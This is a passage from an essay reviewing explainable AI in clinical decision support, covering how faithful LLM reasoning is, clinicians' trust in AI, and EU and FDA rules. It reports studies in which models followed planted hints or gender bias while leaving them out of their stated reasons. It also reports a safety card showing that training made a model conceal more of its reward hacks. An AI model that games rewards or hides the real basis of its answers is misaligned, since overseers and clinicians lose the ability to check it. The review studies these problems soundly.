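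In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had each model quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step, then blacked out the quotations one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, by one to five points, yet the paper reports that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. Taken alone, that claim would suggest that the cited findings did more harm than good. But it compares how often deletions repaired a wrong answer with how often they spoiled a right one, and each model had got only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrong to begin with.

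Agreement between models doesn't show how they reached their answers either. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited between them. Bolla and colleagues see this as a sign that the models reached the same answers by different reasoning. However, two runs of the same model shared only about 3% to 14% of their concepts, even though the reasoning texts were fairly similar. The low overlap may therefore mostly reflect wording, for instance if "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect" count as different concepts.

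A simpler reason not to treat accuracy or agreement as evidence of faithfulness is that a model can get an exam question right because the question resembles one in its training data. Two models with similar training data can both get it right this way. But the experiment doesn't establish that accurate models' explanations are less faithful than those of inaccurate models.

### Steps that do no work

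Editing the written steps tests more directly whether the model uses them. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) deleted steps, shuffled them or cut the text short, then had 14 models continue to an answer. Average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 11 of the models. The study also compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers in nine models, and asking for the reasoning did not improve overall accuracy.

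The researchers also changed the questions. One asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When they replaced "acute" with "chronic", which is a different disease, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

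A model can be right to keep its answer after a question is edited. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A careful doctor might also ignore a new age or sex that doesn't affect the answer. The tests on the written steps are therefore stronger evidence than the edited questions that the written reasoning had little influence on the model's answers.

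Xu, Gao and colleagues call such reasoning decorative. Decorative reasoning doesn't produce the answer, but it may still help a reader check the answer. Calling the reasoning unfaithful would be a stronger criticism, because unfaithful reasoning also misdescribes what did produce the answer.

Most of these models were small, and all the questions were multiple choice. A model may answer an exam question from memory but need written steps for a harder case. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that on harder tasks the text is part of the computation, because the model works from the intermediate results it has written down. A gain in accuracy does not prove this, because in some experiments models also improved when they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering.

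### From early chatbots to reasoning models

Much of the concern about displayed reasoning dates from 2023. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment from that year in which Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions whose right answer was always option B. The models then often chose B on a new question and justified it with other reasons, without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that models could often reach the same answer after a step had been deleted from their reasoning.

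Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found these models generally more faithful than earlier ones, but not entirely faithful. Barez and colleagues cite one comparison in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. In another experiment, with different hints, the figure was about 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

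These percentages also depend on the grader. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models scored 69.7% for faithfulness with one automatic grader and 82.6% with another. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so a doctor who sees only the final answer and a short justification may miss an influence that the reasoning reveals.

The medical tests by Afolabi and colleagues show that some weaknesses have faded while others remain. When the right answer to every sample question was B, the three models almost never wrongly chose B on the next question. But when the researchers added a line that named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the false hint in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

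A model that follows such a hint is partly obeying the user, who may seem to want the stated answer confirmed. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. However, doctors often give hints. A doctor who writes "probably pneumonia" in a request may get back an argument for pneumonia that cites only the fever and the X-ray. The argument would look like an independent second opinion, although the doctor's own suspicion may have produced it.

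Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning text. After this training, the model didn't mention 36.4% of its reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly), up from 11.2%.

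### Is a checkable argument enough?

One reply is that clinicians need to know only whether the model's argument is sound, not how the model reached its answer. Doctors' stated reasons are partly reconstructed too. Zohny points out that much of a doctor's judgment rests on experience and mental shortcuts the doctor can't fully describe. People rely on that judgment anyway because doctors have training and professional standards and will explain their thinking when asked.

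This reply works when a doctor can check the argument against something outside it. If a model advises against adenosine because the patient has asthma, as in the guideline search case, the doctor can look up the contraindication. The warning protects the patient just as well if the model added it after choosing the drug. Barez and colleagues accept that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model copied from similar cases, though they warn that the explanation could also hide a systematic error.

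Checking does require medical knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three about the same for trustworthiness and ease of understanding.

The reply fails when a model relies on something improper and doesn't mention it in its explanation. Matton and colleagues showed this outside medicine by asking GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. An employer could have checked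 one of them against the application and found every statement in it true.

Something similar can happen with patients. When Xu, Gao and colleagues changed the patient's demographic details in one medical question, the answer for a sepsis-like illness went from urgent to non-urgent, and both clinicians judged the change harmful. A doctor who saw only one version would have had nothing to compare it with. It is unclear how common this is. In the 30 medical questions that Matton and colleagues tested, patients' demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers.

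Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. Investigators can cross-examine a person and check their account against documents, training can teach a model to keep its real aims out of its text, and researchers may inspect a model's internal workings in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's mind. The first reason is weak, because a model is in one way easier to cross-examine. Researchers can give it the same patient again with only the ethnicity or insurance status changed, which they can't do with a doctor who remembers the case. Comparing a model's explanations with people's therefore doesn't excuse developers from running such tests, especially since one model may advise on patients in many hospitals.

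Many researchers still assume that the reasoning a model displays reflects how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o, with further checks, to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning. Of the 35 about medicine, 14 based their methods or safety arguments on this assumption.

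## What makes clinicians accept and use an AI system in practice?

When clinicians describe how they would use an AI system at work, they tend to care more about whether it is right and what to do next than about how it reached its answer. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and simulated cases, so it is a better guide to what clinicians say they need than to what makes them use a system.

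### Two explanations for one alert

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care. Eleven had used decision support without AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. Each interview ended with two scenarios from a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each patient, the screen showed two lists of three factors behind the alert, each from a different explanation method. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was at the top of one list and missing from the other. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

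Few of the clinicians minded the conflicting lists, provided the alert was accurate. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Staff respond to an alert like this by examining the patient, and the examination will be much the same whichever factor is at the top of the list. Treatment advice is different. One senior doctor would trust the tool on which patients to see first, but not on the choice of drugs or doses.

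However, the alerts in both scenarios were correct. On a real ward, clinicians don't know whether an alert is correct when it appears, and conflicting explanations might be one of the few signs that something is wrong. The clinicians did value explanations in complex or unfamiliar cases and for junior staff, and 12 of the 14 linked trust to whether the system's output matched their own thinking.

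Interviews are better for finding out which views exist than how common they are. If one clinician in five holds a view, 14 interviews have a 96% chance of including at least one person who holds it. Six of the 14 clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation, but even if the sample had been random, the share among all clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 71%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through their clinical contacts, and some of the other eight may have agreed without raising the point. Interviews also can't show how these clinicians would respond to a real alert.

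### When do clinicians look for reasons?

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff who provided HIV care in South Carolina. Only four were physicians, and the others included nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers. The participants thought aloud while looking at three invented patients with a low, medium or high risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer suppresses the virus. Charts made with LIME, a method that approximates a model's behaviour around one patient, showed which features had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The participants then completed a questionnaire and an interview.

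One participant quoted by Wu and colleagues would open the explanation only if the AI's risk level differed from their own impression. Wu and colleagues present this as a general pattern but quote no one else. Clinicians who did this would save time, but they would miss errors that both they and the AI made. They would also be reading explanations when these have the most influence. Among the medical students in Wuhan, explanations helped most when the AI corrected a wrong answer and did the most harm when the AI contradicted a right one.

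Other participants wanted reasons they could act on. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that would be the problem to fix. Another imagined seeing that homelessness accounted for part of the risk, which would be a reason to involve a social worker. But LIME, like SHAP, can't show how much the risk would fall if the patient found a home.

Some participants had little use for the prediction itself. One could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load and wanted advice on what to do about it. Participants rated the prototype 4.33 out of 5 for ease of use and learning, and 3.96 for trust. However, the prototype was a static mock-up, and the researchers told participants that the risk levels were only illustrations, so the ratings don't measure how much they would rely on a working model.

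### Eight kinds of information about sepsis

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used working AI displays to study treatment for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The researchers first observed six US intensive care teams on morning rounds, without AI, and interviewed some of the clinicians. They then asked 25 fellows, who had finished residency and were specializing further, to think aloud while planning treatment for four difficult cases based on real patients. Each fellow used a different AI display for each of three cases and had no AI for the other.

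The displays combined eight kinds of information, drawn from the 100 past patients most similar to the one on the screen. The table shows how the fellows tended to use each kind.

| Information | What fellows did with it |
|---|---|
| Features typical of similar patients | No visible effect |
| Features unusual among similar patients | Looked again at conflicting signs |
| Risk score | Felt surer of a plan if the risk was high or low, tested a treatment cautiously if it was moderate |
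| Difference in risk between treatments | Chose between options they were already weighing |
| How often other clinicians chose a treatment | Had second thoughts if few had chosen it |
| Whether most clinicians chose the same plan | Moved towards the majority, or felt free to choose if there was none |
| Mention of a treatment | Considered an option they might have overlooked |
| Recommended plan | Adopted it if it fitted their assessment, otherwise adapted or rejected it |

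Seeing a treatment mentioned in an AI display may have been enough to change some clinicians' plans. One patient, a man in his 70s, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. All the displays for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. With groups this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the displays had no effect.

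An experiment that counts only whether doctors accept a recommendation would miss cases where the AI's display influences their decision but they don't follow the AI. For another patient, a display flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw this looked for further evidence about her heart and decided that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested.

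Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether these decisions were good. All six fellows who saw a recommendation to stop the man's second blood-pressure drug accepted it. His own doctors, however, had kept him on several, and nobody knows which plan would have been better.

### Did seniors test the AI while juniors leaned on it?

AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals, predicts dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It plots the risk over time, lists the most influential factors, compares the patient with others and adds an LLM-written summary. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested it with 16 people, including two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary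 of the same records.

The researchers analyzed screen recordings from 12 participants.

| | Seniors (9) | Juniors (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over points on the risk curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Moving between past and current data | 1.69 | 0.40 |
| Paging through the list of factors | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| Seconds per case without AICare | 114 | 111 |
| Seconds per case with AICare | 132 | 75 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors challenged the AI's logic ("adversarial verification"), while juniors used it as a scaffold for their own analysis. The differences in mouse movements were statistically significant, but the changes in time were not.

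This contrast is weaker than it looks. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years of experience, but its tables show that at least two of the three recorded juniors had more. The tables are consistent with the three being one resident and the two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years of experience. If so, the recordings mostly compare doctors with nurses.

Mouse movements also don't show why a doctor hovers over a curve. The doctor may be trying to refute the AI, or may just want to read a number on a chart that several participants found cluttered. One chief physician said she used AICare to check whether her own reasoning was consistent with the data, which sounds more like seeking confirmation than trying to refute the AI.

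The interviews do show that clinicians can lose trust in a system when they see its reasons. The same physician objected when the LLM listed digestive disease as a factor although the patient's record showed none. But clinicians could welcome unusual reasons if they seemed medically plausible. Another doctor, who normally concentrated on albumin and potassium, said the AI's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had broadened her thinking and would prompt her to check the literature.

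Participants found the work less demanding with AICare, and their confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. There is no good evidence that they became more accurate. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight participants, who got 29 of 40 cases right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. The seniors among them improved from 14 to 20 out of 25, while the juniors fell from 11 to 9 out of 15. These differences could easily be due to chance.

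### Which format do clinicians prefer?

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to compare three explanation formats. The first was a SHAP chart, and the second was a small decision tree, which can be read as a series of if-then rules. The third was a Bayesian network, which represents the links between symptoms, test results and outcome as probabilities. Five of the doctors specialized in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each read ten real COVID-19 cases, with predictions of whether the patient needed a hospital bed or could go home.

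SHAP was the favourite in 58 of the 100 assessments. The infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, but the emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP 44% of the time and the tree 36%. An emergency doctor who thought aloud during the task liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors have in mind. The two doctors who thought aloud read SHAP faster, spending an average of 17 seconds on it and more than 30 on the tree.

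The doctors agreed with the AI's prediction in 86 of the 100 assessments, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Evidently, they did so despite having pleasant, readable explanations. However, the doctors always saw the five correct predictions first, which may have made them less critical of the later ones. The researchers also counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from the hospital's decision during the pandemic, and some of these patients may have been borderline cases. The experiment can't show whether one explanation format led to more agreement than another, because the doctors saw all three before they answered.

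Preferences also depend on how researchers ask about them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread, ten participants compared three kinds of explanation with a system that gave none. Although they did not have to adopt any system, they said they were most likely to adopt one that showed which inputs had mattered (a median of 5, where 3 meant no preference). But they rated this format slightly less useful than explanations in terms of broader concepts (3.5 against 4).

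Patients and doctors may want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, perhaps because these suggest what a patient could change. A hospital that shows both groups the same text may therefore satisfy only one.

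### Accuracy, time and fit with the work

Many of the conditions clinicians name for using an AI system have little to do with explanations. Nine of the 14 Australian clinicians mentioned evidence that the tool works, and one doctor said they would trust it sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital. Eleven said trust would grow through repeated use and good results.

A model that looks accurate in testing can still seem unreliable on a ward. If 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a tool flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. A nurse who responds to every alert will find a deteriorating patient only about 30% of the time. The Australian clinicians warned that too many false alarms would erode trust. An explanation might help the nurse dismiss some false alerts faster, but she would still need time to read it.

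Correct advice can also be useless if it arrives too late or repeats what clinicians already know. Sivaraman and colleagues cite research in which clinicians complained about alerts for patients they were already treating. The intensive care doctors in their study saw little need for AI advice on steps already set by guidelines, such as starting antibiotics when they first suspect sepsis. They were more interested in help with decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give, but these were also the decisions where they most doubted that an AI could take everything into account.

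Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result within their existing routine, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. A developer could therefore give doctors plenty of information about a model without answering their main question.

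Doctors may also hold AI to a different standard from other tests. In an experiment on diagnosing urinary tract infections, described in DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026), an AI diagnosis convinced 372 Danish general practitioners less than an equally good rapid test. A rapid test result also comes without an explanation, so the lack of one probably isn't the only reason the AI was less convincing. Doctors have used rapid tests for years and know roughly how they work and when they fail.

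### Who answers for a mistake?

Doctors remain responsible for a decision even if an AI suggested it. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* and point out that physicians are, and feel, ethically, professionally and legally responsible for what happens to patients. In the HIV clinic, staff who prescribed drugs were more likely than their colleagues to link their hesitation to liability and to who makes the decision.

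An explanation can help a doctor justify following the AI, for example by citing a guideline that she can copy into the notes. It can also make overriding a warning harder to defend, because if the patient then deteriorates, the AI's plausible reasons for the warning may be on record. A junior doctor in the Australian study had a similar worry, that staff might use a tool's output as a bargaining chip within teams because colleagues trust data on a screen more than someone's intuition.

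An AI system's explanations don't settle who is to blame for an error. The Dutch clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors and uncertainty. A hospital could provide that support through a clear liability policy and a person to call when the system seems wrong, whether or not the system gives explanations.

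### What colleagues think of a doctor who uses AI

A doctor may avoid a useful AI system because of how using it looks to others. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested how such use looks to 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals, most of them physicians. Each read one of three randomly assigned versions of a case in which a doctor assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended a new drug. The doctor either did not mention AI, used generative AI to check a decision, or used it as the main tool to make the decision. The recommendation was the same in all three versions.

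| Doctor's use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Quality of care experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Perceived skill dropped by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect, when the doctor relied mainly on AI. Using AI only as a check reduced that drop by a little over half. Participants still rated generative AI slightly above the midpoint for its usefulness in making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and they rated a version customized for their institution higher (4.96).

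The experiment can't show that the penalty is specific to AI, because the doctor in the comparison version used no aid. Clinicians might also think less of a colleague who looked up a routine diabetes drug in a textbook or rang a specialist. The participants were volunteers from one health system. They answered in August and September 2024, and attitudes may have changed as more doctors have started using AI. The experiment measured opinions about an imaginary doctor and didn't test whether fear of such opinions stops real doctors from using AI.

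None of the versions included the AI's reasons. A doctor who can explain a recommendation in her own words might seem more skilled than one who just passes it on, so explanations could be socially useful even if they never changed a diagnosis. Colleagues can also encourage clinicians to use an AI system. Two of the Australian clinicians mentioned the influence of opinion leaders, and one of them wanted doctors with expertise in deteriorating patients to endorse the algorithm.

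### Explanations in daily use

To learn whether explanations change how often clinicians open an AI system or override its advice, researchers need records from daily use, because interviews and simulated cases can't show this. Ideally, the system would give explanations to some clinicians and not to others.

Evidence on clinicians' use of AI systems in practice appears to be scarce. Few of the studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues measured reliance. AICare is part of daily work at the hospitals that tested it, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often clinicians use it or reject its predictions. They plan to study patterns of use over a longer period. Brown and colleagues cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians reported using some form of machine learning in late 2024. This suggests that many doctors will use such tools even though the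 models are often hard to interpret, but it doesn't show whether explanations would make them use the tools more.

Records over time could also test a prediction by Rahman and colleagues, who conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but they interviewed each clinician only once, and none had experience of AI-driven decision support. A hospital could count how often the same clinicians open the explanations in their first week and six months later. A drop could mean that the tool had earned their trust or that they had stopped checking it, so the hospital would also need to know how often they followed wrong advice.

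## Should explanations be required, and what else could keep trust in line with reliability?

Neither European nor US law gives clinicians a general right to an AI system's reasons for each recommendation. The rules mostly call for information about the system, such as its purpose, data and accuracy. Experiments partly support that emphasis, because explanations of individual outputs have seldom helped clinicians catch errors. There are other ways to keep trust in line with reliability, but researchers have hardly tested them on clinicians.

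### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that cover each system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires them to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override their output.

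These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, which include medical devices. Most software that reads X-rays would fall under the later date. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a system in 2027 and use it for years without these duties ever applying.

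Article 86 of the AI Act gives the right to an explanation of an individual decision to the person affected, not the clinician. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, someone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the AI for an explanation. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could probably comply by telling a patient that software had ranked her as less urgent because of her symptoms and that a nurse had confirmed the ranking, without showing her how the model calculated the result.

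The right covers only the uses in Annex III, so it would not help a patient whose scan an ordinary diagnostic device misread. AlgoSoc says in a legal analysis that it also applies only where EU data protection law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The right starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

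### The US test of independent review

US law treats explanations differently, as one condition for exempting software from medical device regulation. A 2016 statute excludes decision support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a medical device. One criterion is that the software is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. Software that fails this criterion is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device.

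Software that analyzes medical images fails a different criterion, so it remains a device however well it explains its output. This applies to most of the systems in experiments with X-rays and skin photographs. The independent-review test matters mainly for software that works from text and individual test results, such as an LLM given a case history.

The FDA updated its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the test in other ways. The table compares the guidance with the European rules.

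| Rule | Information about the system | Reasons for one output |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Purpose, accuracy, risks, correct use | Information that helps explain the output, where applicable |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Abilities and limits | Help with interpreting the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in the decision | Main elements of the decision, if the affected person asks |
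| FDA guidance | Purpose, inputs, method, data, validation results | Relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data |

The FDA also says that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to a patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to a guideline. For the 67-year-old woman with the fever, a program could list a guideline's criteria for severe pneumonia, mark the ones she meets and warn that one blood result is missing. Her doctor could check that list without a SHAP chart or an account of the model's internal calculations.

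Software for urgent decisions fails the test because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can avoid regulation, but a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. A sepsis alarm also counts as a medical device. The guidance says that urgency makes automation bias worse, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper. Experiments with clinicians would be better evidence, but few have varied the time available.

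An official said at a public meeting in March 2026 that an LLM can pass the test if it sufficiently enables independent review (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The agency may ask for usability testing but has no specific recommendations on what it should show. This is a serious gap, because a clinician may be able to review the basis for a recommendation and still be misled by it. Chanda and colleagues point out that developers treat cited sources as the main safeguard against LLM errors, assuming that people will check them. In their experiment, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up if they thought a source supported the LLM's wrong one.

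The rules for generative AI may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess risk on two scales: how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

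### Why clinicians might need reasons

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations. They found no consensus and no sign that opinion was moving in either direction.

Supporters of requiring explanations start from the clinician's responsibility. A doctor has to justify a decision to the patient, and perhaps to a court, which is hard if she cannot say why the software recommended it. If she thinks a patient has heart failure and the AI outputs only "pneumonia", she also has no reasoning to compare with her own.

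Supporters also argue that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they do not know why they were made. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, makes this argument about AI decisions in general, but the argument also applies to a patient whom a hospital has put low on a waiting list.

A well-known pneumonia model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because hospitals had given patients with asthma intensive care and more of them had survived. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score could recognize the problem. The philosopher Alex John London replies that the model may have correctly predicted what it was built to predict, the risk of death under usual care. The danger comes from using that prediction to decide who needs intensive care. Either way, someone had to see how asthma affected the score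 to notice the danger, though a developer could have done this before hospitals used the model.

### Why validated performance might be enough

Critics reply that medicine has never required a known mechanism. Doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and lithium without fully understanding how they work, because experience and trials show that they are effective. Blackman and Veerapen add that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. Consent to treatment depends on knowing the risks and benefits, which a patient can weigh without knowing how a drug or an algorithm works.

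Supporters of requiring explanations object that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. One model beat expert eye doctors during its development, but could not grade many of the images from a poorly lit clinic in Thailand. This is a good argument for local testing but a weaker one for explanations, since the clinic could have discovered the problem by counting the images the model failed to grade.

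Blackman and Veerapen also compare unexplained AI to clinical guidelines. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh these recommendations against everything else they know, and could do the same with an AI's output. The comparison is imperfect because guidelines often grade the evidence behind each recommendation, so a doctor can tell which ones rest on opinion.

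Their most ambitious argument is mathematical. If A is the set of all possible algorithms for a task and E is the subset that people can understand, then:

best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

A rule that allows only E therefore cannot raise the best achievable performance, and may lower it. The inequality is true, but it proves less than they suggest. The loss may be zero, and developers, who have no guarantee of finding the best algorithm in A, may find a good one in E more easily. The argument also does not apply to saliency maps or SHAP, because these methods leave the model unchanged. Finally, patients depend on how well clinicians perform when using the software, and that can get worse even as the software improves.

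Blackman and Veerapen conclude that nobody has shown explanations to be necessary when a clinician makes the final decision, but they accept the case against unexplained AI that acts on its own.

### How both sides fare against the evidence

The experiments are evidence against the claim that explanations let clinicians catch errors. In the hospital trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11 points, and heat maps recovered only about two of them. Written explanations made wrong advice more damaging for the medical students in Wuhan. Stated reasons are also an unreliable way to expose improper influences on an answer, because language models often leave such influences out.

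The same experiments undermine the critics' answer that a clinician stands between the AI and the patient. Blackman and Veerapen argue that explanations don't help, citing a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But if clinicians struggle with this, they are also a weak safeguard for AI without explanations.

Critics also underestimate how explanations can help someone who could not have found the answer alone. A doctor who has missed a thin fracture may recognize it once a box marks it, and one who has overlooked the danger of adenosine in asthma can look up the warning. These examples count against Blackman and Veerapen's argument that an explanation is useless to a clinician with no other information to go on because she cannot assess it.

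Together, these results support requiring evidence of performance in every case, but explanations only where a clinician can check them against the patient, the image or a guideline. The evidence should include how clinicians perform with the software, because the model that Groh and colleagues tested widened the gap between skin tones in primary care physicians' diagnoses, even though the model was equally accurate across skin tones. Regulators could also require evidence that explanations work. A developer who claims that a display allows independent review could show clinicians a mixture of right and wrong recommendations, with and without the display, and count how often they overrule the wrong ones.

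Patients also need an answer, but a doctor can explain her own decision, including why she followed or rejected the software's advice, even if the software gave no reasons. That would satisfy much of what Article 86 requires, but it would not show patients whether the AI treated them fairly. Judging that requires figures for many patients.

### The AI's record on similar patients

Instead of explaining its answer, a system could show how often it was right about similar patients in the past. In a controlled study reported in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave 272 participants information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but seeing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system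 any better.

A worked example shows why the local figure could matter. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the fever thinks there is a 40% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's answer is "pneumonia". Its overall accuracy is 85%, which for simplicity is the same in patients with and without the disease. The doctor should then raise her estimate to:

(0.40 × 0.85) / (0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15) = 79%

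But if the AI was right in only 60% of cases like this one, she should raise it only to 50%. If she relied on the overall figure, she would be much too confident.

A record of this kind might also have revealed the problem with the hospital trial's model, which gave everyone aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia. A note that the model had usually been wrong about patients in this age group would have been easier to interpret than highlighted bones.

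Finding enough similar cases with confirmed diagnoses is difficult. If the AI was right in 24 of 40 such cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. If it was right in 6 of 10, the range is about 30% to 85%. A broader definition of "similar" gives more cases but may hide the weakness the doctor needs to know about. A new system would have no local record, and an update could make an old record misleading.

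The abstract by Gurney and colleagues refers to the people studied only as participants and gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how much such a display would help clinicians. The closest display tested on doctors, in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, also drew on similar past patients, but it showed their features, risks and treatments rather than how often the AI had been right about them. Reading one more figure should take little time, but doctors could reject correct advice if the AI's record looked poor.

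### A confidence figure in place of reasons

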